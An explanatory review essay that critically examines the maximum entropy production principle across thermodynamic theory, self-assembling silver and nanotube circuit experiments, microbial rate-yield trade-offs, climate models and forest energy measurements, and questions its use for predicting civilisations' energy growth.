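According to Ziegler's principle, the flows that occur under constant forces are the ones that dissipate the most power, out of all those for which the power supplied equals the power dissipated. The 2-volt battery is an example. The principle is correct near equilibrium, where Polettini shows that it implies Onsager's reciprocal relations, a set of symmetries between linked flows. In some materials, for instance, a temperature difference drives an electric current and a voltage drives a flow of heat, and the two effects have matching strengths.

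He then tests the principle farther from equilibrium with two unconnected water pipes. In one, the flow is smooth and the pressure loss is proportional to the flow rate. In the other, the flow is turbulent and the pressure loss is proportional to the square of the flow rate. If each pipe dissipates 100 watts, Ziegler's principle gives the correct total of 200 watts but assigns 80 to the smooth pipe and 120 to the turbulent one. It implies that the pressure loss in one pipe depends on the flow in the other, even though neither pipe affects the other.

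In *The restrictions of the Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, Martyushev and Seleznev (2013) follow Ziegler in distinguishing "compound" systems, whose entropy production is the sum of parts that depend on separate flows, from "complex" systems, whose flows influence one another. They hold that the principle applies only to complex systems, which excludes the two pipes because they are compound.

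This reply works less well against Polettini's other example, a system that hops at random and at equal rates among three linked states. Its entropy production contains a product of the two independent flows, so it isn't a sum of separate parts. Ziegler's principle requires a particular combination of measurable coefficients to be zero, but here that combination equals 1/3. A defender could still object that a three-state process is too simple to represent a piece of matter. Martyushev and Seleznev themselves call the principle a working hypothesis when flows are not proportional to forces.

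### A food web made of chemicals

In *Testing entropy production hypotheses in non-linear steady states*, Bruers (2007) built a counterexample that resembles an ecosystem. A reservoir supplies a resource chemical. A "consumer" chemical uses the resource to make more of itself, and a "predator" chemical uses both the resource and the consumer. The consumer and predator eventually break down into waste. Six reactions connect the chemicals, and the model obeys the known laws of thermodynamics.

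Bruers used it to test three claims:

- The complicated part of a system settles where its own entropy production is highest. In the model, the steady states did not match this prediction.
- Where several steady states are possible, the most stable one produces the most entropy. In the model, a less stable state sometimes produced more.
- A stronger driving force leads to more entropy production. In one stable state, entropy production failed to rise as the supply of raw material increased.

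He knew of no real chemicals that behave in exactly this way. But he pointed out that if no such system could exist, that would itself be a new physical law.

Martyushev and Seleznev have a general answer to chemical counterexamples. They regard a system of reactions as compound, however complicated its behaviour, if each reaction keeps its own rate constants when combined with the others. They add that an experienced chemist or radio engineer could design a compound system whose entropy production behaved in any way at all.

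This concession matters for predictions about civilisations because they have engineers. People already build insulation, batteries and dams to slow dissipation. If engineers can make entropy production behave as they like, we can't use a physical principle that excludes their designs to predict what an advanced civilisation will do.

The distinction between complex and compound also becomes harder to apply as systems grow. Martyushev and Seleznev expect the principle to become basic to the study of biological, economic and social systems, but the entropy production of the alternatives is hardest to measure in these systems.

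### A law, or a way to make predictions?

Martyushev and Seleznev describe other limits on the principle that make it less useful for forecasting. In its classical form, it gives only the local relationship between forces and flows, such as how much heat a given temperature difference drives through a material. When that relationship is put into the full equations for a system, they write, entropy production "can demonstrate here any behavior". So even if Ziegler was right about every small piece of matter, the total entropy production of a planet could rise, fall or oscillate.

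They also propose a broader version, in which a system at each level of its development responds to outside conditions in the way that maximises local entropy production. Their example is a crystal growing in a solution. It starts with flat faces but may grow branches once it reaches a certain size, and they cite studies in which this change maximised local entropy production. A civilisation might be a still higher level, but this is an analogy until somebody works out which states are possible and how much entropy each would produce.

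Other defenders treat the principle as a method of inference, much as Jaynes treated probability. They predict the highest entropy production that the known constraints allow. If the prediction fails, they conclude that they have missed a constraint. The theorists James Dyke and Axel Kleidon considered it misguided to look for a version of the principle that guarantees accurate predictions.

On this view, maximum entropy production can be useful without being a tendency of nature. Someone who knows nothing about the inside of an electrical device might use it to make a reasonable guess about the current, then revise the guess on discovering a resistor. The wrong guess wouldn't refute the method, nor would a correct one show that electricity tends to dissipate energy as fast as possible. A civilisation's aims, laws and technology would count as constraints, so we would need to know a good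 deal about them before making a prediction.

Martyushev and Seleznev argue that the principle can be refuted after all. They propose measuring entropy production when a complex system switches from one pattern to another. If the state with the lowest entropy production were the most probable, their broader version of the principle would be false. The test is fair if researchers agree beforehand that the system is complex. Otherwise they could dismiss an unwelcome result by reclassifying the system.

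### England's theory of adaptation

Jeremy England approached the subject from the other end, by asking how much heat certain changes must give off. In 2013 he published a lower limit for anything that copies itself:

Q/kT + ΔS/k ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Q is the heat released in making one copy, T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system. The copying rate is g, and δ is the rate at which a copy reverts to its ingredients. The limit exists because releasing heat makes a change harder to reverse. A replicator that copies itself much faster than the copies revert has to release enough heat to keep the reverse process rare.

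Suppose a molecule copies itself once an hour and falls back into its ingredients once every ten years, with no change in its internal entropy. It must then release at least 11.4 kT of heat per copy. Copying ten times as fast raises this minimum to only 13.7 kT. A less durable molecule could copy itself at the same speed while releasing less heat.

The formula sets a minimum for the heat a replicating molecule releases, but it does not imply that releasing more is an advantage. Two equally fast and durable replicators might release very different amounts, one just over the minimum and the other a thousand times as much. The wasteful one gains nothing from the extra heat, and if energy is scarce it will probably lose to the other, as Lotka expected.

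England's 2015 theory of dissipation-driven adaptation applies to matter that need not copy itself. In the theory, an outside force, such as light or vibration, keeps pushing a group of particles. Now and then a particle absorbs enough energy to cross a barrier into a new position, where it gives off the energy as heat. It can't easily cross back without that energy. Over time, the particles may collect in arrangements that they reached by absorbing and dissipating a lot of energy.

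How likely an arrangement is also depends on how much energy it contains and how easy it is to reach, so dissipation favours one arrangement over another only if these factors do not outweigh it. The theory concerns the heat that particles gave off on their way to an arrangement, and they may dissipate very little once they are there.

A driven system may become better at absorbing energy, or it may settle where the drive barely reaches it. Sand on a vibrating metal plate does the latter. The grains bounce about, dissipating energy, until they collect along the lines where the plate hardly moves. There they absorb almost no energy, and dissipation is at its lowest.

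### Maximum entropy production and the evolution of life

In *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics for the Birth and Evolution*, Sawada, Daigaku and Toma (2025) defend the much stronger claim that the principle has governed life from its origin to the present, as long as conditions stayed far from equilibrium.

The model begins with chains of nucleic acid that help to copy one another. When their initial concentration is about one and a half times a threshold that depends on how fast the chains form and decay, their number grows exponentially, and so does the entropy they produce.

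But copying alone explains this growth, since anything that gives off heat each time it is copied will produce more entropy as it multiplies. The model gives no reason to think that the molecules multiply *because* doing so produces entropy, and it fits Dawkins's answer, DNA survival, just as well as Tyler's.

A simulation of an idealised chemical reaction gives the principle better support. The chemicals could form several persistent patterns, each with a different number of peaks. The pattern with five peaks produced the most entropy and was the most stable against random disturbances. However, the wavy rolls in a heated liquid are evidence against the principle, so a general rule would have to explain both cases.

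Sawada and colleagues also cite a study of a simple chemical system with two stable states as evidence for the principle. Martyushev and Seleznev would probably regard such a system as compound and therefore exclude it. So even the principle's defenders disagree about where it applies.

For later stages of evolution, the review relies mostly on the observation that dissipation has increased. Groups of cells must use energy to manage themselves as well as to keep each cell alive. Humans later used tools, fire and factories, which dissipate energy outside their bodies. Sawada and colleagues call this "external entropy production" and regard it as a continuation of the same process. However, Lotka's principle predicts much the same history, because people who tap new sources of energy can support more people.

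Dormant organisms are a better test, because they survive by dissipating less. The review describes tardigrades, tiny animals that nearly shut down their metabolism when they dry out, and a lotus that flowered from a seed believed to have lain buried for more than 2,000 years. Sawada and colleagues do not count these as exceptions, because the principle applies only far from equilibrium. But they define "far from equilibrium" as the conditions in which a dissipative structure, a pattern maintained by a flow of energy, is stable. An organism that shuts down therefore falls outside the principle by definition. Natural selection can explain dormancy without such an exemption, because an organism can preserve its genes while producing almost no entropy, as the lotus seed did.

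## Laboratory experiments on self-organising matter and microbes

Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, placed self-assembling silver particles in a simple electrical circuit, where the maximum entropy production can be calculated in advance from Ohm's law. Nobody can do this calculation for a forest, so we can't check whether a forest reaches its maximum. Han and colleagues concluded from their results that the maximum entropy production principle also drives civilisations up the Kardashev scale.

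### A chain of silver

Each sample was a glass vial containing two steel needles 6 millimetres apart and about 10 millilitres of alcohol with silver flakes or tiny silver wires suspended in it. A constant voltage V drove current through the sample and a fixed resistor, which limited the current much as scarce food limits a population.

At first the particles float separately and hardly any current passes. The electric field then gives each particle a positive and a negative end, so neighbours attract one another and line up. If a chain reaches from one needle to the other, the resistance of the sample collapses within about a millisecond. With R for the sample's resistance and R_s for the resistor's, the heat given off per second is

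P(sample) = V²R/(R_s + R)²

P(circuit) = V²/(R_s + R)

Dividing by the temperature, 295 kelvin, gives the entropy production rate. As with Bruers's adjustable resistor, the heat produced in the sample peaks when R equals R_s, while the total heat for the whole circuit keeps rising towards V²/R_s as R falls. The table gives the values for a source of 80 volts and a resistor of 500,000 ohms, one of the combinations used in the experiment.

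| Resistance of the sample | Heat in the sample | Heat in the resistor | Heat in the whole circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000,000 ohms (no chain) | 0.13 milliwatts | 0.001 milliwatts | 0.13 milliwatts |
| 500,000 ohms | 3.20 milliwatts | 3.20 milliwatts | 6.40 milliwatts |
| 17,600 ohms (a good chain) | 0.42 milliwatts | 11.94 milliwatts | 12.36 milliwatts |

In 21 runs with a single sample of flakes, the final current averaged 0.966 of the maximum, which matches the last row of the table. The circuit as a whole dissipates nearly as much as it can, while the chain gives off only 13 per cent of the heat it could.

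### How much 96.6 per cent proves

The current, as a fraction of its maximum, is R_s/(R_s + R). Any sample with less than a tenth of the resistor's resistance therefore scores above 0.9. A piece of copper wire laid between the needles would score above 0.999 without organising itself. So the high score shows only that silver conducts much better than the resistor. The flakes' formation of a chain is surprising, but the attraction between polarised particles explains it without any principle about entropy.

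The average also leaves out failures, because all 21 samples in the table formed chains. Han and colleagues report that some of their silver wire samples formed no chains under nominally the same conditions, because the wires sank to the bottom first. If a quarter of the flake samples had also failed and carried almost no current, the average would have been about 0.72. Han and colleagues accept that the principle is probabilistic and may hold only when the voltage is strong enough to overcome gravity and random motion.

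Knowing the maximum also isn't enough to predict how long a system will take to approach it. In the tests with silver wires, the waiting time was inversely proportional to roughly the 6.5th power of the voltage, so halving the voltage made the wait about ninety times as long. Even at the same voltage, waiting times differed by up to a factor of a hundred.

The problem of which system's entropy production to count arises here too. Belkin, Hubler and Bezryadin (2015), in *Self-Assembled Wiggling Nano-Structures and the Principle of Maximum Entropy Production*, ran a similar experiment with carbon nanotubes in toluene. They varied the circuit's resistor over three orders of magnitude, and the fluid's resistance moved towards the resistor's, the value at which the fluid itself produces the most heat. They took this as strong evidence for maximum entropy production, but noted that the entropy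 production of the whole circuit never reached its maximum. In the silver-flake experiment, the whole circuit came close to its maximum, while dissipation in the chain itself fell almost to zero. Both results were taken as support for the principle, although the system considered was the fluid in one experiment and the whole circuit in the other.

A plainer explanation for why the fluid settles near its own peak comes from the same line of experiments. In *Evolution of avalanche conducting states in electrorheological liquids*, Bezryadin, Westervelt and Tinkham (1998) applied 100 volts to carbon particles in toluene. The current jumped about, sometimes by a factor of a hundred, until the fluid's resistance had fallen to that of the resistor, and then became steady. Until that point, every improvement in the chains makes the fluid hotter, and hot chains burn out, but further improvements cool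 the fluid, so the chains survive. They simulated this by assuming that order keeps growing and that any chain breaks above a certain heat, and got curves much like the measured ones.

The peak is also broad. When the fluid has half or double the resistor's resistance, it still gives off 89 per cent of its maximum heat, so a fluid drifting slowly past the peak can look as if it has stopped there.

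These structures can look alive. Some clumps of nanotubes grew arms that touched the far electrode, pulled back and reached out again. This went on for about an hour and stopped when the heat in the fluid reached its maximum. The structures can also fail when the carbon is reused. After a few runs with the same sample, the current dwindled to zero over about a day, and after about ten runs it no longer grew at all.

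### The same chain with a different power supply

All of these circuits had a constant voltage. With a constant current instead, as with the two resistors at the fork, a chain that lowers the resistance would *reduce* dissipation. If matter organised itself to dissipate more, chains should stop forming at constant current.

nLab, an online mathematics and physics wiki, reproduces a comment by David Lyon on high-voltage experiments in which metal spheres roll about in a viscous fluid. Lyon, whose academic adviser had studied such systems, wrote that the force on the spheres always lowers the resistance, whether the experimenter holds the voltage or the current constant. Dissipation therefore ends up at a maximum under constant voltage and at a minimum under constant current. The comment gives no data, but the physics is simple, and anyone with a suitable apparatus could check the claim in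 an afternoon by changing the power supply.

Not every structure makes it easier for energy to flow. Kawazura and Yoshida (2011), in *Comparison of Entropy Production Rates in Two Different Types of Self-organized Flows*, modelled two kinds of flow in heated fluids. Convection rolls carry heat along and act like an extra wire beside the first. Zonal flows, which are bands that run across the direction of the heat in some plasmas, suppress turbulence and act like an extra resistor in line. The stable state in each case was:

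| | Constant flow of heat | Constant temperature difference |
|---|---|---|
| Convection rolls | Lowest entropy production | Highest entropy production |
| Zonal flows | Highest entropy production | Lowest entropy production |

Whether self-organisation raises or lowers dissipation therefore depends on both what the structure does and what drives it. Kawazura and Yoshida place most natural processes in the left-hand column.

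Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon (2020), in *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution*, interpret such experiments more cautiously. They work with metal beads in a shallow dish of oil, which form branching "trees" that move about and collect electric charge. When the experimenters broke a tree up with a rod, the beads formed a new one, often of a different shape, which carried about the same current. They compare this behaviour to foraging and healing. But they give a counterexample to the general principle that systems maximise entropy production. An ordinary resistor at constant voltage warms up, its resistance rises, and its entropy production falls. They call themselves "largely agnostic" about whether maximum entropy production drives biological evolution, because their experiments offer little evidence either way.

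### Two vials and one current

The new part of the silver experiment is competition between two vials of flakes for a limited current. Han and colleagues connected the vials in parallel, so both always had the same voltage. In 14 of 15 paired runs, only one vial formed a lasting chain. The total current averaged 97.6% of the maximum.

Ohm's law largely explains why usually only one vial forms a chain. With an 80-volt source, an average chain reduces the voltage across both vials to less than 3 volts, and single samples of flakes needed a source of at least 40 volts to assemble. The slower vial therefore lacks the field it needs, and its flakes sink. The exception was the run at 300 volts, where both vials formed chains and carried 0.540 and 0.439 of the maximum current. In a run at 130 volts, the other vial formed a chain and took over after the first chain eventually broke.

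Han and colleagues interpret the result as an example of Swenson's law, with the circuit selecting the path that produces entropy fastest. But they observed only that the first chain to connect shuts out the other. To show that the better-conducting chain wins, they would need to know how well the losing vial would have conducted on its own. They could find out by running each vial alone, shaking it, and then running the pair.

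They also suggest that competition may make the winner slightly more efficient, since 0.976 is higher than 0.966. But every paired run used the 500,000-ohm resistor and at least 80 volts, while the single runs included a smaller resistor and lower voltages. The eight single runs with that 500,000-ohm resistor and at least 80 volts average 0.980, so the winners were no more efficient under comparable conditions.

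The measurement could hardly have detected a loss either, because a second average chain would raise the current only from 0.966 to 0.983 of the maximum, which is less than the ordinary scatter between single runs. In a version of the paper dated May 2026, Han and colleagues concluded that competition kept the circuit below its maximum. In a later version, they concluded that it approaches its maximum with or without competition. They regarded both conclusions as compatible with the principle, which suggests that the experiment was not a severe test of it.

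### From silver to stars

In their discussion section, Han and colleagues argue that life is a structure maintained by a flow of energy, that such structures tend towards the paths that dissipate energy fastest, and that a technological civilisation can keep finding new energy sources. They conclude that climbing the Kardashev scale is "not optional or cultural" for any long-lived civilisation. They predict that humanity, if it survives, will use a planet's worth of power within 200 to 500 years and a star's worth 3,000 to 10,000 years later.

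Their graph gives different dates. It extends two centuries of human energy use at 1.5 per cent growth a year, and reaches the planetary level around 2600, the stellar level around 4100 and the galactic level around 5600. The second step therefore takes 1,500 years, not 3,000 or more. The last date is impossible, because a signal leaving Earth today would have travelled only about 3,600 light-years by then, and the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the extrapolation ignores relativity. It also does not depend on the silver experiment, because it uses only the data on past energy use.

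Han and colleagues compare the heat in the resistor to the heat from factories and power stations, because both arise outside the structure that causes them. This analogy is also weak, because the resistor represents losses in the supply. A civilisation like a mature silver chain would lose nearly all its power in the cables and have little left to use, whereas people build factories for what the factories make.

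The power source also differs. In the circuit, a better chain draws more power from the source. A star shines at the same rate whatever anybody builds around it, so a civilisation can only intercept more of its light. That would increase entropy production, but the experiment doesn't show that any civilisation will do it.

Han and colleagues rightly warn that the principle becomes circular if people infer the constraints from the result, so they chose a circuit whose maximum they could calculate beforehand. They lose this safeguard when they turn to civilisations, because they say the constraints expand as life spreads, which leaves no maximum to compare with. They also speculate that civilisations beyond the stellar level would compute so efficiently that they produced minimal detectable waste heat, while still producing entropy as fast as possible. The theory would then fit whether or not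 astronomers detected strong infrared emission.

### Why fast growth is wasteful

Microbes reproduce, so unlike a silver chain, they can show what natural selection favours. According to *Food environments select microorganisms based on selfish energetic behavior*, yeast gets about 32 molecules of ATP, the fuel for most work in a cell, by burning a molecule of glucose with oxygen, but only 2 by fermenting it. Yet baker's yeast ferments much of its sugar even when it has plenty of oxygen.

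In 2001 the biologists Thomas Pfeiffer, Stefan Schuster and Sebastian Bonhoeffer argued that a trade-off between speed and yield could explain such behaviour. *The complex relationship between microbial growth rate and yield* summarises the thermodynamic reason for this trade-off. If a cell captured all the free energy in its food, nothing would be left to drive the reaction, and it would stop. To speed the reaction up, the cell has to let some of the energy escape as heat.

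In a simple model of this trade-off, the speed of the reaction is proportional to the share of free energy the cell does *not* capture. If the cell captures a share y, its sugar use is proportional to 1 − y and its ATP production to y(1 − y).

| Share captured | Sugar used per hour | ATP made per hour | ATP per unit of sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

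The cell makes ATP fastest when it captures half the energy, just as the silver sample heats most when it takes half the voltage. A cell that captures 90 per cent gets nearly twice as much ATP from each unit of sugar, but makes it only about a third as fast.

The top row has the highest dissipation, but a cell that behaved that way would starve. So even selection for speed alone favours the greatest *useful* power, which is close to what Lotka proposed, and dissipation stays far below its maximum possible rate.

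Microbes that use food wastefully, growing little on each gram, don't necessarily give off more heat. Respiring a mole of glucose releases about 2,900 kilojoules of free energy, while fermenting it to alcohol releases only about 230 and leaves the rest in the alcohol, which other organisms can use as fuel. A fermenting cell would have to use sugar more than twelve times as fast as a respiring one to dissipate as much energy.

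Real cells have thousands of reactions, so the trade-off needs evidence from living populations. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* cites two experiments in which yeast kept for a long time on a steady supply of food evolved to grow faster, and its yield fell.

### Shared flasks and private droplets

Fast growth is an advantage when microbes share a food supply. Suppose a fast strain doubles every hour, while an efficient strain doubles every 90 minutes but makes twice as many cells from the same sugar. In a well-stirred flask that starts with equal numbers of each, the fast strain is 16 times as common after 12 hours. The fast cells consume most of the sugar that the efficient cells save. Yet a flask of only efficient cells would end up with twice the population of a flask of only fast cells. Economists call this kind of problem a tragedy of the commons.

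R. Craig MacLean and Ivana Gudelj tested the conflict in 2006 with two nearly identical strains of yeast. One both fermented and respired. The other lacked some of the transporters that bring sugar into the cell, so it took up glucose slowly and relied on respiration. The fermenting strain used sugar wastefully, but it did not always win. *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity* describes how the two could coexist in a seasonal environment, where food arrives in bursts and then runs out. A model reproduced this by assuming that success depends on how fast a cell makes ATP and that one intermediate product poisons the cell if it builds up. These assumptions produced a trade-off between speed and yield that changed with the environment.

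Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013), in *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, grew *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium used to make cheese, in tiny drops of watery medium surrounded by oil. A cell that landed alone in a drop shared its sugar only with its descendants. After the cells had grown, the experimenters combined the drops and spread the mixed cells over new ones. Repeated rounds selected strains with a higher yield, whereas growth in an ordinary stirred culture favours fast-growing ones. The mutations changed how the cells took up glucose and which products they fermented it into.

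The two imaginary strains show why the drops matter so much. Suppose each drop holds enough sugar to produce 1,000 fast cells or 2,000 thrifty ones. If the cells use up their sugar before the experimenter mixes the drops, the thrifty strain doubles its numbers relative to the fast one in every round. After ten rounds it is about a thousand times as common.

But giving each strain its own sugar is not enough by itself for the thrifty strain to win. The fast strain uses up the sugar in its drop in 10 hours, while the thrifty one needs more than 16. If the experimenter mixes the drops after 10 hours, the fast strain has about ten times as many cells, even though it has taken none of the thrifty strain's sugar. The thrifty strain comes out ahead only if the round lasts longer than about 15 hours.

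Most of the drops also have to start with no cells. With an average of one cell for every ten drops, about 5 per cent of the occupied drops contain more than one founder. With an average of one cell per drop, the figure is 42 per cent, and the descendants of different founders share those drops as they would a flask.

On this evidence, selection favours waste when others can take what one saves, or when time runs out before saving brings any benefit. A race for unclaimed stars fits this description. A civilisation that securely holds a star for a billion years is more like a bacterium alone in its drop, and selection among such civilisations would favour those that get the most from their fuel. But a bacterium's success in the experiment also depends on the experimenter releasing its descendants into new drops. A civilisation with nowhere left to spread may last longer or support more people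 by saving fuel, but it will not become more common.

### Where the trade-off gives out

The trade-off between fast consumption and high yield appears only under some conditions. In *“Ant” and “Grasshopper” Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, yeast that consumed glucose faster had a lower yield (correlation −0.74) when the medium contained 0.25 or 1 per cent glucose. The relationship disappeared when the analysis included a much richer medium. *Niche-driven evolution of metabolic and life-history strategies in natural and domesticated populations* likewise found no trade-off in 15 per cent glucose. Fast-consuming and high-yield yeasts also seemed to live mostly in different places, so the direct competition that experimenters set up in flasks may be uncommon elsewhere.

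Knowing that selection has made a strain of bacteria grow fast is not enough to predict how much food it wastes. In *Laboratory evolution reveals a two-dimensional rate-yield tradeoff in microbial metabolism*, Cheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) found that strains of *E. coli* adapted to the laboratory did not fall on a single line from fast-growing and wasteful to slow-growing and efficient. Describing the strains required a second dimension, which involves how quickly they take up glucose.

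Waste products can also help microbes compete. The alcohol that yeast makes poisons many of the bacteria that compete with it for sugar. *Coevolution with bacteria drives the evolution of aerobic fermentation in Lachancea kluyveri* reports an experiment in which some populations of a wild yeast evolved alone and others evolved with a series of competing bacteria, each more tolerant of alcohol than the last. After about 720 generations, the yeast that had evolved with bacteria made more alcohol. Clones from these populations wiped out a test bacterium in 16 to 29 hours, compared with 56 to 60 hours for clones from the populations that had evolved alone.

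Poisoning rivals can't be the whole explanation, because the populations that evolved alone also made more alcohol than their ancestor. *An evolutionary perspective on the Crabtree effect* adds that yeast has lived without competing species in laboratories and breweries for a very long time, yet nobody seems to have seen it stop fermenting, although losing a few sugar transporters would be enough. Yeast probably ferments partly for speed and partly to poison rivals. It gains nothing from the entropy itself in either case.

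Microbes can also change how far a resource is shared. Some yeasts make an enzyme that splits table sugar outside the cell, and neighbours that don't make it can take up the products. *Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve* (2024) found that producers can evolve to make more of the enzyme even when these neighbours are present. The enzyme stays at the cell surface, and producers can adjust how fast they split the sugar and take it in, which leaves less for other cells. Producers therefore keep part of the benefit even when an experimenter hasn't isolated them in separate drops.

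## Measurements of climates, ecosystems and human energy use

Laboratory experiments last hours or weeks, and the experimenter chooses the energy supply. Planets, forests and human societies have used sunlight and fuel for far longer, at scales closer to those of a civilisation. But researchers cannot rerun them under different conditions, so most of the evidence comes from comparing different places or periods.

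### Heat between the equator and the poles

The maximum entropy production principle owes much of its reputation to a climate model. The tropics absorb more sunlight than the polar regions, and winds and ocean currents carry part of the surplus heat towards the poles. In 1975, the climate scientist Garth Paltridge tried to predict this flow with a model that divided the Earth into ten zones. Many different flows were consistent with conservation of energy. Paltridge found, more or less by trial and error, that the flow producing the most entropy gave a climate much like the real one, as Lorenz recounts in *The Lucky Engine* (2025).

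A model with only two zones shows why there is a maximum. In Lorenz's version, each square metre absorbs 300 watts of sunlight at low latitudes and 170 watts at high latitudes, and each zone radiates heat according to its temperature. A heat flow F from the warm zone at temperature T₀ to the cool zone at T₁ produces entropy at the rate

F × (1/T₁ − 1/T₀)

Entropy production is zero if no heat flows, and zero again if 65 watts flow, because both zones then reach the same temperature. The table gives values for heat flows in between, in milliwatts per kelvin for each square metre of the planet.

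| Heat flow (watts per square metre) | Temperature difference | Entropy from the heat flow | Total, including absorption of sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 °C | 0 | 880.3 |
| 16 | 27 °C | 3.4 | 883.2 |
| 32 | 18 °C | 4.5 | 885.3 |
| 48 | 9 °C | 3.4 | 886.6 |
| 65 | 0 °C | 0 | 887.0 |

The real Earth is near the middle row. Any flow between about 22 and 42 watts gives at least 90 per cent of the maximum, so finding that a planet was "near maximum entropy production" would mean little. Predicting the flow itself is harder, and the model does so without information about winds or currents.

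In 2001, Lorenz and three colleagues found that the same method gave roughly the right temperature differences for Mars and for Titan, Saturn's largest moon. Titan's atmosphere moves about a hundredth as much heat as the Earth's for each degree of difference between equator and pole. Scaling up the Earth's figure by air pressure and rotation would have given a very different answer.

But the method ignores how much air a planet has and how fast it rotates, though both should matter. The Moon gets as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth, so the two-zone model would predict a large flow of heat to its poles, even though it has almost no air to carry the heat. Jupp and Cox, in *MEP and planetary climates*, added atmospheric thickness and rotation to the model and found that the original predictions held only where the atmosphere could carry enough heat.

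Lorenz's explanation is that an atmosphere can move heat in many ways at once. In his example, a smooth, large-scale circulation alone would settle at a flow of about 52 watts, while small eddies alone, with a hundred times the friction, would settle at about 10. A mixture can settle anywhere in between. Lorenz counted the possible mixtures and found more near the maximum than far from it. He assumes that the atmosphere spends equal time in each mixture, and he concedes that the principle "has yet to find a secure footing".

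The right-hand column of the table raises a more serious problem. Nearly all the Earth's entropy production occurs when sunlight, emitted at nearly 6,000 kelvin, is absorbed and becomes heat at a few hundred kelvin. If one includes absorption, entropy production is highest when the poles are as warm as the equator, so the principle would wrongly predict that they are. The principle works only if one leaves absorption out and counts just the entropy produced by heat flowing between the zones, which is about half of one per cent of the total. The two-zone model also leaves out rising air and thunderstorms. In full climate models, vertical motion accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the entropy that heat and moisture produce as they move through the atmosphere.

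Defenders can reasonably restrict the principle to the movement of heat through air and water. But then its success with climates can't support Tyler's view of life, because the restricted principle doesn't cover turning sunlight into heat. The principle also "has yet to become remarkable for its practical applications", as Paltridge (2009) wrote in *A Story and a Recommendation about the Principle of Maximum Entropy Production*.

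### Cool forests

The best-known measurements supporting the idea that living things speed up dissipation were taken from an aircraft. Schneider and Kay (1994), in *Life as a Manifestation of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, argued that ecosystems degrade more of the incoming sunlight as they develop. A mature ecosystem should therefore have a cooler surface than a young or damaged one, because cooler surfaces give off lower-grade heat. They tested this with infrared measurements that Jeffrey Luvall and Richard Holbo had made over an experimental forest in Oregon. The last column below is a rough estimate of entropy production, calculated from the other two.

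| Site | Surface temperature | Sunlight absorbed (watts per square metre) | Entropy production (watts per kelvin per square metre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarry | 50.7 °C | 718 | 2.1 |
| Clear-cut | 51.8 °C | 799 | 2.3 |
| Planted Douglas firs, 25 years old | 29.9 °C | 854 | 2.7 |
| Natural regrowth, 23 years old | 29.4 °C | 895 | 2.8 |
| Douglas firs, 400 years old | 24.7 °C | 1,005 | 3.2 |

The order is the one Schneider and Kay expected, but the old forest produces more entropy mainly because it is darker, rather than because it is cooler. Their argument assumes that every site absorbs the same amount of sunlight, whereas the old forest absorbed 40 per cent more than the quarry. Its lower temperature adds only about 9 per cent to its entropy production. *Entropy in Landscape Ecology*, an editorial, reports a similar result from northern forests and bogs, where Kuricheva and colleagues found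 that the amount of radiation absorbed mattered much more than surface temperature.

Schneider and Kay also calculated that the quarry "degraded" 62 per cent of the sunlight it absorbed and the old forest 90 per cent. They counted heat that warms the air or evaporates water as degraded sunlight, but not heat that the ground radiates away. Yet radiated heat is degraded sunlight too, because a rock turns all the sunlight it absorbs into low-grade heat, including the part it radiates as infrared.

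Trees cool the land. According to *Amazon deforestation causes strong regional warming*, the dry-season surface temperature rose by more than 5 °C between 2001 and 2020 in places that lost a lot of forest. Much of the cooling comes from water evaporating through leaf pores, which plants have to open to take in carbon dioxide. A plant loses 200 to 500 grams of water for every gram of material it makes. When water is scarce, natural selection favours saving it. Cacti, for example, open their pores only at night, although this makes them worse at cooling the desert.

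More recent measurements suggest that entropy production does not keep rising as a forest matures. Stoy, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Vegetation on the Ecosystem Radiative Entropy Budget*, used instruments on towers to compare 64 sites. They defined the maximum as the entropy a surface would produce if it absorbed all the sunlight that fell on it and stayed as cool as the air. In North Carolina, an abandoned field reached 78 per cent of this maximum, the kind of pine forest that replaces such fields reached 88 per cent, and the hardwood forest that eventually replaces the pines reached 85 per cent. Holdaway, Sparrow and Coomes (2010), in *Trends in entropy production during ecosystem development in the Amazon Basin*, had proposed this pattern of a rise followed by a slight fall. Satellite data in *Solar Energy Transformation Strategies by Ecosystems of the Boreal Zone* broadly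 agree with it.

Scores at the 64 sites ranged from 31 per cent, in an Oklahoma crop field, to 95 per cent, in a Swedish conifer forest. But a high score does not require life, since a wet black cloth would score nearly 100 per cent. *A Photon Force and Flow for Dissipative Structuring* presents the near-maximum entropy production of a mature spruce forest as a sign that thermodynamics guides evolution. It also calculates that an ocean almost 100 metres deep would produce about as much entropy.

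Competition for light explains dark forests without any such guidance. A leaf that reflects light wastes it, and a gap in the leaves lets light through to a rival. Schneider and Kay themselves wrote that survival was as important to life as dissipation. Another of their examples, a Florida marsh that received hot water from a power station, fits either account, because anyone would expect an ecosystem to use less energy after heat had damaged it. The marsh had about a third less living matter than a similar marsh nearby, and its flow of energy and material was about a fifth lower.

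Ecologists disagree about which quantity grows as an ecosystem develops. Nielsen, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Thermodynamics in Ecology*, describe two schools, one focused on the useful energy that ecosystems store and the other on the energy they degrade. A growing forest stores more energy and also degrades more, so its growth can't show which of the two, if either, selection favours.

### The Earth, the Moon and their neighbours

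Tyler's claim that life makes the Earth better than the Moon at degrading sunlight is easy to check. Kleidon and Fraedrich, in *Biotic Entropy Production and Global Atmosphere-Biosphere Interactions*, give a formula for a planet's entropy production per square metre:

σ = I(1 − α)(1/T − 1/T_sun)

Here I is the incoming sunlight averaged over day, night and all latitudes, α is the fraction the planet reflects, T is the temperature at which it radiates heat to space, and T_sun is the temperature of the Sun's surface. For the Earth, I is 340 watts, α about 0.30 and T about 255 kelvin, which gives 0.9 watts per kelvin.

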